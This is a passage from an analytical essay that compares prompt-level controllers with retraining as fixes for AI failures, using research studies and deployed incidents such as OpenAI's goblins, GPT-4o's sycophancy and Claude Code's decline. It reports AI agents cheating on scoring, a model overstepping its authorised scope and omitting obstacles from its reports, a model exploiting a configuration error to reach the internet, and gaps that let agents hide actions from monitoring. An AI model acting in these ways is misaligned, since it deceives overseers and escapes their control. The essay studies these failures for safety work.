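A controller is of little use if the people it should restrain can remove it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's prompts, checkers or filters. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of the weights. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on subjects related to biological weapons.

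The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. Another version used a trained classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and other text replaced the removed documents so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

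The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about facts related to biological weapons but not directly dangerous. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46% on the original questions, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they scored the probability of each answer without showing the model the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they had no apparent loss of general knowledge.

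O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted this training far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. The main safeguard used for comparison was circuit breaking, which trains adapters to disrupt the internal activations that harmful text produces. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

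The filtered models lacked the facts but could still use them when the prompt supplied them. They did well on 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented it from using the abstract in this way. But an attacker who fine-tuned the model and put the abstract in the prompt defeated every defence in the study.

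All the rival fixes changed the weights, so the experiment did not test a controller. Open-weight models, however, are a rare case in which one can argue that retraining is necessary without testing controllers one by one. Anyone with a private copy can run the model without a controller, so the failure rate that matters is that of the model alone. If that rate is too high, only a change to the weights can lower it. This argument doesn't show that the change has to come from filtering the training data, and it doesn't apply to a model that runs only on the developer's servers, where the developer can check every request and answer.

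Filtering may also work only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. They suggest that a model learns a fact from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the fact, while a tendency such as complying with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact. If they are right, deleting every training dialogue in which someone ignores a correction might not stop the booking assistant from ignoring corrections.

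### Adding texts about well-behaved AI

Adding examples worked better than removing them in a study of such tendencies. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether a model's behaviour depends on what its training texts say about AI systems. They compared four models of 6.9 billion weights:

- one trained on ordinary web text
- one trained on web text with most discussion of AI removed
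- one with about 1% added text in which AI systems behave badly, for example by deceiving their developers
- one with about 1% added text in which AI systems face the same temptations and behave well.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad action. Before any fine-tuning, the ordinary model chose the bad action on 45% of the main questions. Removing the discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding texts about good behaviour lowered it to 9%. The researchers had based the added texts on the situations in these questions, so they also tested 1,503 questions whose situations they hadn't used in the texts. The rate on those questions fell from 40% to 6%.

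All four models then went through the same fine-tuning, which taught them to follow instructions and prefer better answers. Tice and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models with several system prompts, short instructions placed before the user's message. These prompts amount to a controller arm. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action on the main questions, and includes two models that other organisations trained.

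| Model | No system prompt | "You are an AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Bad behaviour added | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Good behaviour added | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Llama-2 7B | 44.1% | 29.6% | 18.8% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 17.3% | 13.0% | 7.7% |

The longest prompt lowered the ordinary model's rate by only 1.4 points, while the added texts about good behaviour lowered it by 21.7. With a target of 15%, only the texts were enough. But the prompt was a weak controller, because it was a single sentence with no examples and no mention of the kinds of temptation in the test.

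The same sentence also worked much better on the two outside models. It cut Llama-2's rate by more than half and brought OLMo-2's below 8%, lower than that of any of the four experimental models. This shows that a developer can get the rate below 10% without this particular kind of pretraining, but it doesn't explain why the prompt works so well on OLMo-2, which differs from the four models in many ways. The four models' fine-tuning was also not aimed at this failure. Only a small part of it concerned safety, and that part was mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, so better-targeted fine-tuning might have closed much of the gap.

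Before fine-tuning, the model trained on texts about bad behaviour did worse than the one trained on ordinary text (51%, against 45%), but after fine-tuning it unexpectedly did better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. Someone who tested the models only before fine-tuning would have drawn the opposite conclusion about which text to use.

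Among the good examples, stories with friendly AI characters worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes decisions, perhaps because the documents resembled the test. The researchers could do only one training run per condition, so the study's error bars cover differences in question wording but not chance differences between runs.

### Early or late in training

If a late change in training works as well as an early one, a developer can retrain an existing model instead of starting again. Tice and colleagues tested this by adding the texts about good behaviour at different points in training. The table gives the share of bad actions on the main questions, measured after fine-tuning and without a system prompt.

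| When the model saw the texts | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Only in the last 9% | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Only in one extra billion tokens at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% |

After fine-tuning, the extra billion tokens gave nearly the same result as adding the texts throughout training, with about a tenth as much added text. Training one of these models from start to finish cost about $35,000. At that rate, the last billion of its roughly 550 billion tokens would cost less than $100, not counting the cost of writing the texts. So in this case the developer didn't need to train from scratch or plan the change in advance. Texts about bad behaviour also had a lasting effect when added late. Models that saw them only near the end of training still chose the bad action about 45% of the time after fine-tuning.

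In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that the best time to introduce them depends on the decoding rule. They trained four models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. For three of the models, they started adding examples of refusals and harmful text that they had rewritten to explain the danger after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. Until then, these models trained only on text rated as safe, as the fourth model did throughout.

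The harmful examples could also carry a special tag, which the model learned to predict like any other token. The tag made possible a new controller, SafeBeam, which keeps several candidate continuations while the model writes and drops any that make the tag likely. With SafeBeam, models were safest when the additions began at the start of training. With an ordinary decoding rule, the base models and those trained to follow instructions were safest when the additions began after 20% or 60% of training. The base model that had seen only safe text was the least safe.

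After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at 0% or 20% gave the best results with ordinary decoding, although the paper's summary recommends 20% to 60%. An early start did no visible harm to general ability. The average score on seven standard tests was 37.2% with a start at 0% and 35.6% with a start at 60%.

Sam and colleagues describe this as an effect of timing, but a model that starts later also sees fewer of the added examples. Separating the two effects would take another arm with the same number of examples over a shorter period. The study's controller, SafeBeam, needs a model that has learned the tag, which shows that training can determine which controllers are available. It also means the study can't show how well a controller would work on a model without this training.

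The same is true of activation steering. Steering towards a concept such as an emotion begins to work only at intermediate pretraining checkpoints, as the model's internal signals for that concept become easier to separate from others. Even closely related concepts, such as anger and sadness, become steerable at different stages. So a developer who finds that a steering direction has no effect in an early checkpoint should try a later one before concluding that steering can't fix the failure.

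### Training that changes how fast a model learns

Two models can give equally good answers and still need different amounts of training to learn something new. In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, an early controlled experiment on how training affects the speed of learning, Ma, Wang and Chai (2024) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch and added corrective feedback. Each model tried to continue a sentence, a trained teacher model showed its own continuation, and a reward favoured language that was advanced for that stage of training.

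On one set of common words, models trained with this feedback got halfway to their best predictions after about 130 steps, compared with about 870 for ordinary training. Models took about 790 steps with only their own attempts and about 400 with only the teacher's examples, so the combination worked best. The advantage was smaller on stricter measures of learning, and the method needs an already trained teacher. The experiment had no controller arm because it measured the speed of training itself.

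Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, asked whether the way rewards are assigned affects later learning. The design comes from animal experiments in which two animals receive the same outcomes but only one can influence them. Schulz used identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, which played a game of choosing A or B twice:

1. The first copy usually received a reward for answering B and then A, and rarely for anything else.
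2. The second copy received exactly the same list of rewards, whatever it answered.
3. After 64 training updates, Schulz kept only the weights and trained both copies on a new version of the game.

The first copy had control over its rewards because they depended on its answers. In all eight pairs, it learned the new game faster, with an average advantage of 4.0 points in expected reward, though both copies ended up equally good. Schulz also trained copies that had received no rewards in the first game. They learned about as fast as the copies without control, which suggests that the difference arose mainly because control helped, rather than because random rewards did harm.

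A simpler explanation is that the copies had practised different answers, because only one had a reason to repeat B and A. Copies with control had beaten copies that received no rewards by 3.8 points. When Schulz trained other copies on the same practised answers without the rewards, they gained 3.4 of those points. In a second experiment, both copies therefore received the same prewritten answers and the same number of rewards, and only the link between answers and rewards differed. The copies with control still learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, with an average advantage of 8.7 percentage points. They also started the new task 2.9 points ahead, which may have contributed to their faster improvement.

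An ordinary evaluation before the new training could have missed the difference or even ranked the copies in the wrong order. For two of the four goals in the first experiment's new game, the copies with control started slightly behind but were about 10 and 12 points ahead after four updates. Schulz could predict the advantage from the weights before the new training began, using a simplified calculation of how each training step would change the answers.

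This matters for the cost limit in the definition of necessity. Two booking assistants that both ignore 5% of corrections may need very different amounts of training to stop, and their failure rates alone won't show which needs less. A short trial run on each would give a better estimate. Schulz also suggests that a scoring program might slow later learning if it gives the same answer different rewards at different times, but the experiments tested only rewards that always depended on the answers or never did. They used two very small models and artificial games. It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from control or just from training that keeps pushing the answers in one direction.

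### Automated researchers and ten failures

In most of these studies, people chose a change to the training and tested it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) instead had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to repair ten failures in models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

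For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training program and ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then tested the model, and the agents shared their results. They were not allowed to use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

The score for each safety test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closed:

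(trained score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to a perfect score of 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage over three to five tests. Closing 80%, 80% and 20% of the gap on three tests gives a geometric mean of about 50%, while the ordinary average would be 60%. If a method brings no improvement on one of the tests, its overall score is zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest test.

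Chen and colleagues found that the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten failures, in a further test that the agents had never seen. They also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The second comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could improve their methods after each result, while the researchers had one attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it is probably partly due to luck. This objection applies less to the results on the unseen test. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and did better than the untrained model in nearly all simulated conversations designed to provoke the failures.

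No controller could be among the study's winning methods, because the rules required every method to return trained weights. Adding one would have been easy, since the tests were already in place. For example, running the sycophancy tests with an instruction not to agree with false beliefs would take minutes. The study shows that retraining can substantially reduce ten failures in small models, and that searching for a training method has become cheap (about $4 an hour per agent, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the researchers). This makes it more practical to give retraining and controllers equal effort, but automated searches need supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including agents that resubmitted the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

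### What retraining can damage

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training that repairs one behaviour can weaken others, which is called forgetting. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the trained model's 95% interval was entirely below the original model's on tests of knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. That rule catches only large losses. On a test with 500 questions and accuracy near 60%, each interval extends about 4 points either way, so a model could lose 8 points and still pass. A non-inferiority margin would be stricter, because a method would pass only if the results showed that any loss was smaller than a limit set in advance.

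Tice and colleagues report that average accuracy on seven general tests was 49% for the ordinary model, 45% when the texts about good behaviour ran throughout pretraining, and 47% when they came only at the end. Individual tests fell further, with accuracy on a test of physical common sense dropping from 66% to 55%. But it dropped to 54% with texts about bad behaviour, so the good behaviour in the texts was probably not the cause. The added text, the different order of the data or chance could each explain the drop, and only repeated training runs could distinguish between them.

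A common precaution against forgetting is to mix earlier material into the new training. Half of the extra billion tokens in Tice and colleagues' late version came from the previous stage, and Schulz trained the copies on an older game at every update. The training method can matter too. Schulz cites earlier findings that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers causes less forgetting than fine-tuning on fixed examples, but those comparisons changed the data as well as the method.

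Retraining can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training examples. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of unsafe examples begins to behave badly in many other situations. Tice and colleagues tried to prevent this with their texts about good behaviour but failed. Even fine-tuning on harmless tasks such as mathematics can weaken a model's refusals.

Training sometimes has the opposite of its intended effect. O'Brien and colleagues wrote false versions of the biology documents, expecting that training on them would further reduce the filtered models' knowledge of biology. The training often raised scores on the biology questions, perhaps because the models became better at guessing from biological vocabulary. In the grammar experiments, training on text aimed at one pattern improved performance on some other patterns and worsened it on others, while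 the overall score generally held steady.

These effects are hard to predict from the training examples, so tests of a retrained booking assistant on unrelated tasks should cover refusals and honesty.

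## Cases from deployed systems

Companies that run language models for the public usually have to repair failures quickly, and they rarely keep some users on the unrepaired version for comparison. Their accounts can show how a failure arose and what the company did about it, but seldom how well each repair worked. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three such failures. A fourth case, in which OpenAI held back a finished model, is known mainly from news reports.

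### OpenAI's goblins

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so "goblin" could still have been rare after the increase. A word count also needs a rule for separating legitimate uses from the habit. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

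The first clue to the cause came after GPT-5.4, when the words became even more common. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as a response without that personality.

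The prompt didn't explain why the habit grew from one model to the next, so OpenAI examined the training. It used Codex, its programming agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for a nerdy style favoured the outputs with creatures. Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. Fine-tuning may have spread the habit further, because developers reuse model outputs as training examples, and the examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins.

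OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. If its users then received the same kind of answers as everyone else, this alone would have removed about two-thirds of the goblin mentions, and OpenAI did see a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, used the words more than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy option. When employees noticed the habit while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The instruction, which appeared twice, was not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as reported in Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

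For a lasting fix, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes can help only models trained afterwards, and OpenAI did not report how often such a model mentions goblins.

So training caused the habit but a prompt suppressed it, which shows that a failure caused by training does not always need retraining to control it. The evidence for the cause is good but incomplete, because OpenAI did not report training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward. The outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in general, which the reward was designed to favour. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and rescoring the outputs would show whether the word itself raised the reward.

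The evidence that the instruction worked is much weaker, since OpenAI published no figure for its effect. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Because companies usually keep system prompts as short as possible, he assumed that the model would mention goblins a lot without the instruction. His assumption is reasonable, but it rests on the instruction's existence rather than on a measurement of its effect.

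Anyone with access to GPT-5.5 in Codex could have measured the effect of the instructions that mention goblins. OpenAI published a command that copies the model's instructions, deletes every line containing "goblins" and starts Codex with the rest. A researcher could give Codex the same few hundred requests with and without those lines and count the mentions of creatures in the answers. The researcher would first need to check that the deleted lines contain no other instructions.

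### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and made it noticeably sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. There is no failure rate for this behaviour. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

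That trial was an A/B test, in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one, so OpenAI had a control group before the launch. But OpenAI judges such trials by signs of approval, including how often users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update had added a training reward based on those clicks. The trial therefore partly measured what the training had optimised, and a flattering model was likely to do well. Scoring both models' answers for flattery would have been a better test.

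OpenAI attributed the failure to a combination of changes. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, explained the failure more simply, as the result of focusing too much on short-term feedback. Both explanations concern training, but the system prompt may also have contributed. The AI newsletter Interconnects pointed out that OpenAI had changed the prompt as well as the weights.

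OpenAI finished rolling out its GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, a change it says was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

A rollback replaces a model's weights with those of an earlier version, so it is neither a controller nor retraining. It requires an acceptable earlier version, and it discards any improvements from the update. In this case, OpenAI lost changes that it had hoped would help the model make better use of memory and more recent data.

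For the longer term, OpenAI planned to change its training methods and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said it would block a launch over behavioural problems even when they are hard to quantify. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try a model before release.

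OpenAI began the rollback the day after changing the prompt and published no measurement of the prompt's effect, so the rollback doesn't prove that the prompt had failed. With hundreds of millions of users and a good earlier model, OpenAI had good reason to restore that model without waiting to find out. The rollback also reversed all the changes in the update at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. Running the old and new weights with each of the old and new prompts on the same conversations would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training. Finding out which training change was responsible would require training more models, each without one of the changes.

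### Claude Code's decline

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that the agent had become worse at programming. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

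Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but less capable answers |
| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, and the model became forgetful |
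| New limits on the length of answers in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

The API, which other companies' programs use to call the same models directly, was not affected. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, also concluded that the fault lay in the software and not in the models. Like the Grok incident of May 2025, this failure began outside the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes earlier failures of this kind, in which three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

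The length limits were themselves an outside fix for a model's fault. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic was about to release, wrote much longer answers than its predecessor. Anthropic used training, prompts and product changes to shorten them. One line in the system prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. The line passed several weeks of internal tests. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The length limits had made the code worse, and the first tests were too narrow to reveal it.

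Anthropic's quick fix in each case was to undo or correct the change. This was easy once it knew what was wrong, but finding the bug and confirming that it was the cause took over a week. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. The lower reasoning effort lasted longest, 34 days, partly because it was a deliberate choice. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and Anthropic reversed the decision when users said they preferred better answers.

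To prevent similar failures, Anthropic said it would test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately and introduce risky changes gradually. It also said it would limit instructions meant for one model to that model and have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code.

The system prompt test provides the best evidence in the four cases about the effect of a single change, because only the prompt differed between conditions. But Anthropic did not name the test that showed the 3% drop or give a margin of error, and the largest drop among many tests is partly due to chance. The evidence for the deleted reasoning is the faulty code, which explains why the model forgot its reasons for earlier actions but does not show how many of the users' complaints resulted from the fault.

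Fortune reported that some users doubted Anthropic had found every problem. If the three changes were the only causes, complaints should have fallen between 10 and 16 April, when none of the changes was in effect, and risen again afterwards. Anthropic did not publish daily complaint counts. Even with them, this check would be imprecise, because some people install updates late and news coverage prompts more complaints.

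Retraining would have been a poor response to this failure, because changing the weights cannot restore reasoning that a program has deleted. When a product gets worse, its developer should first run the failing cases on the model without the product's software. If the failures disappear, the developer should look for the cause in that software.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra,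 on two safety tests, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report in *The Wall Street Journal* did not name them. OpenAI gave no failure rates.

Results for the earlier models show how much such rates can depend on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the finished product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated cyberattacks, also without the standard safeguards. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2% of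 runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who claims that one model stays within scope better than another therefore needs to name the test.

The cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's problems is not publicly known. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that the model had improved on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task becomes hard. Jain said it is difficult to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles. Training a model to persist could plausibly make it overstep more often, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that tests this.

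As a quick fix, OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public and left GPT-6 Astra in place, which had the same effect for users as a rollback. For a lasting fix, it planned to find the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. That suggests further training, but the article doesn't describe the data, rewards or length of any new training run.

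OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The successor may not have solved the whole problem. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting was one of OpenAI's two stated reasons for shelving GPT-6.1, but a comparison with GPT-6 doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes a good test result less reassuring.

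OpenAI's decision to work on the model does not prove that retraining was necessary, because the company has not published results for GPT-6.1 Astra with controllers aimed at its two failures. One program could refuse any call to a tool that the user had not approved, and another could compare the model's report with the log of its actions. But an approved tool can still be used for something the user didn't want, and an agent that has to ask for permission too often becomes less useful. Instructions alone seem unreliable here, since the UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes went on attacking after being told that anything not listed was out of bounds. A program that blocks the call does not depend on the model's obedience.

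OpenAI used a blocking controller for a related failure in the same weeks. In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused training of its most capable models, cut off their internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Complete isolation is practical during training but not for a product that has to use websites. The isolation also has to be built correctly. Earlier in the year, a review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

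### Speed, reversibility, reach and evidence

The table compares the main fixes. Reach means which products or models a fix affects.

| Fix | Speed | How to reverse it | Reach | Published evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblin instruction | Added during testing | Delete the lines | GPT-5.5 in Codex | None |
| Changes to the goblin reward and data | Too late for GPT-5.5 | Train again | Later models | None |
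| GPT-4o prompt change | Two days after the full rollout | Edit the prompt | ChatGPT | No figures |
| GPT-4o rollback | About 24 hours to complete | Restore the update | ChatGPT | No figures |
| Claude Code corrections | 4 to 34 days after each change | Change the software again | Claude Code and two related products | A 3% drop on one test, linked to one prompt line |
| Replacement of GPT-6.1 Astra | 50 days | Return to GPT-6 Astra | All products using the new model | Comparison with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1 |

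Changing a prompt was fast, but in two of the cases finding the cause took much longer than applying the fix. OpenAI first noticed the goblins in November 2025 and retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. A controller can reduce a failure before anyone understands it, as the GPT-4o prompt was meant to do. This is a practical advantage over retraining, whichever works better in the end.

The reward behind the goblins was applied under one personality, but it changed the model's language in answers to users who had never chosen that personality, because every product used the same weights. The instruction in Codex could not correct those answers. Claude Code's faults, by contrast, did not affect customers who called the same models through the API. Changing the weights is therefore more attractive when a failure appears in many products, but it can spread side effects just as widely.

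A company can easily reverse a change to the weights only if it has kept a good earlier version. Even then, traces of the failure can survive in the training data. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but the examples used to train GPT-5.5 still contained references to goblins, so it also had to filter the data.

None of the companies published a fair comparison between a controller and retraining. The comparison would take little work for the goblins, since a program can do most of the counting. For sycophancy or overstepping, it would require a careful scoring rule and many conversations, but a company could run it on stored requests without exposing any user to the faulty model.

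Public cases are also an unrepresentative sample. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their detailed accounts after users complained or noticed something odd. When a company corrects a failure with one line in a prompt before users notice, it has little reason to publish anything, so these cases can't show how often a controller is enough.

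## Tests of whether a fix lasts

A fix that passes its trial can stop working later if someone switches the controller off, the company moves to a newer model, users start asking for different things, or another company runs the system. To test for this, a developer can make each change on purpose and measure the failure rate again. The table shows which results favour a controller and which favour retraining.

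| Change | Favours the controller | Favours retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the controller | The failure returns, but the controller can always run in practice | The fix has to work without the controller, and the retrained model does |
| Replacing the model | The old controller works on the new model | The old controller fails, but the same training works again |
| Shifting the task | The controller still repairs the failure, and the retrained model doesn't | The retrained model still avoids the failure, and the controller misses it |
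| Changing who runs the system | The new operator wants the controller and keeps it | The new operator can leave the controller out and has a reason to |

### Removing the controller

A withdrawal test removes a controller, or the instruction it supplies, to see whether the failure returns. When tested on the same cases, a model with frozen weights should fail as often as it did before the controller was added. For example, if goblins reappeared after someone deleted the goblin instruction from Codex, this would show that the system depended on the instruction. It would show that retraining is necessary only if the fix must work without the instruction.

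That depends partly on how often the controller will be missing. If it is missing from a share u of requests, the overall failure rate is

u · F(without) + (1 − u) · F(with).

Suppose the booking assistant uses the old date in 20% of dialogues without its ledger and in 2% with it. If the ledger is unavailable for 1% of requests, the overall rate rises only to 2.18%. If the target is 3%, the ledger could be unavailable for up to about 5.6% of requests. The developer could also have the program refuse to book anything while the ledger is down, so that an outage causes delays instead of wrong bookings.

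Sometimes the failure doesn't return after the controller is removed. The provider may have updated the model, or earlier messages in the conversation, written with the controller's help, may still be preventing the failure. Testing an unchanged version of the model in new conversations rules out both explanations. If the failure still doesn't return, the controller was probably doing little to prevent it.

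### Training the controller's effect into the model

If a fix has to work without the controller, the developer may still be able to use the controller for training. Distillation trains a model to imitate another system, here the same model with its controller. In the simplest version, the developer collects outputs produced with the controller and uses them to train a model that runs without it.

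*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used the kind of training that Lin and colleagues applied to split instructions. The model answers without a helpful prompt, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of a frozen copy that is given the prompt.

On medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 59.4% alone and 66.4% with a prompt written for the task. Without the prompt, it scored 71.0% after the simpler kind of distillation and 76.3% after this one. The distilled model did better than the prompted model it had imitated, so copying the prompt's effect can't explain the whole gain. Practice on medical questions may also have helped. Distilling an irrelevant prompt of the same length would show how much of the gain came from the prompt's content.

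Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, distilled a whole program. Its tasks included predicting criminal charges from descriptions of Chinese court cases and identifying types of chemical reaction. The program looks up similar examples with known answers and prompts Qwen3-8B for a draft answer. It then looks up examples that share the draft's answer and others that don't, and prompts the model for a final answer. The table compares this program with several ways of training the same model. F1 is a score that falls when the model misses a correct charge or adds a wrong one.

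| System | Criminal charges (F1) | Reaction types (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.3% | 30.1% |
| Original model with the controller | 60.2% | 79.0% |
| Model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning | 62.4% | 90.0% |
| Distilled model | 69.5% | 90.8% |
| Distilled model with the controller | 68.4% | 83.6% |

The distilled model did better alone than the original did with the controller, so retraining passes the withdrawal test. But on chemical reactions, ordinary reinforcement learning, which never used the controller, did almost as well. The controller made a larger difference to training on criminal charges, where distillation scored 7.1 points higher than reinforcement learning. The scores for all the trained models are probably a little too high, because Zhao and colleagues report the best result each method reached during training.

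Putting the controller back made the distilled model worse. In one case, a man with heart disease died after a fight, and the correct charge was negligent homicide. The distilled model alone named both this charge and intentional injury. With the controller, it first read five similar cases that all involved intentional injury, and it dropped the correct charge.

GPT-4o read 40 samples of the distilled model's reasoning on each task and judged that 97.5% of those on criminal charges and 90% of those on chemical reactions cited a specific past example, although the model no longer had any examples to look up. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned the controller's way of reasoning. They don't report whether the cited examples exist. If a legal assistant invents precedents, it has a new failure that a test scoring only the final charge would miss.

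Distillation can transfer a procedure, such as planning before solving, but not information that the controller fetches at run time. Zhao and colleagues suggest removing that information from the controller before distilling, to see how much of the controller's benefit remains. The booking assistant could learn to use the latest date in the conversation, but it cannot learn from training whether Friday's train is full. A distilled model also runs without any human review or other safeguards that were part of the controller.

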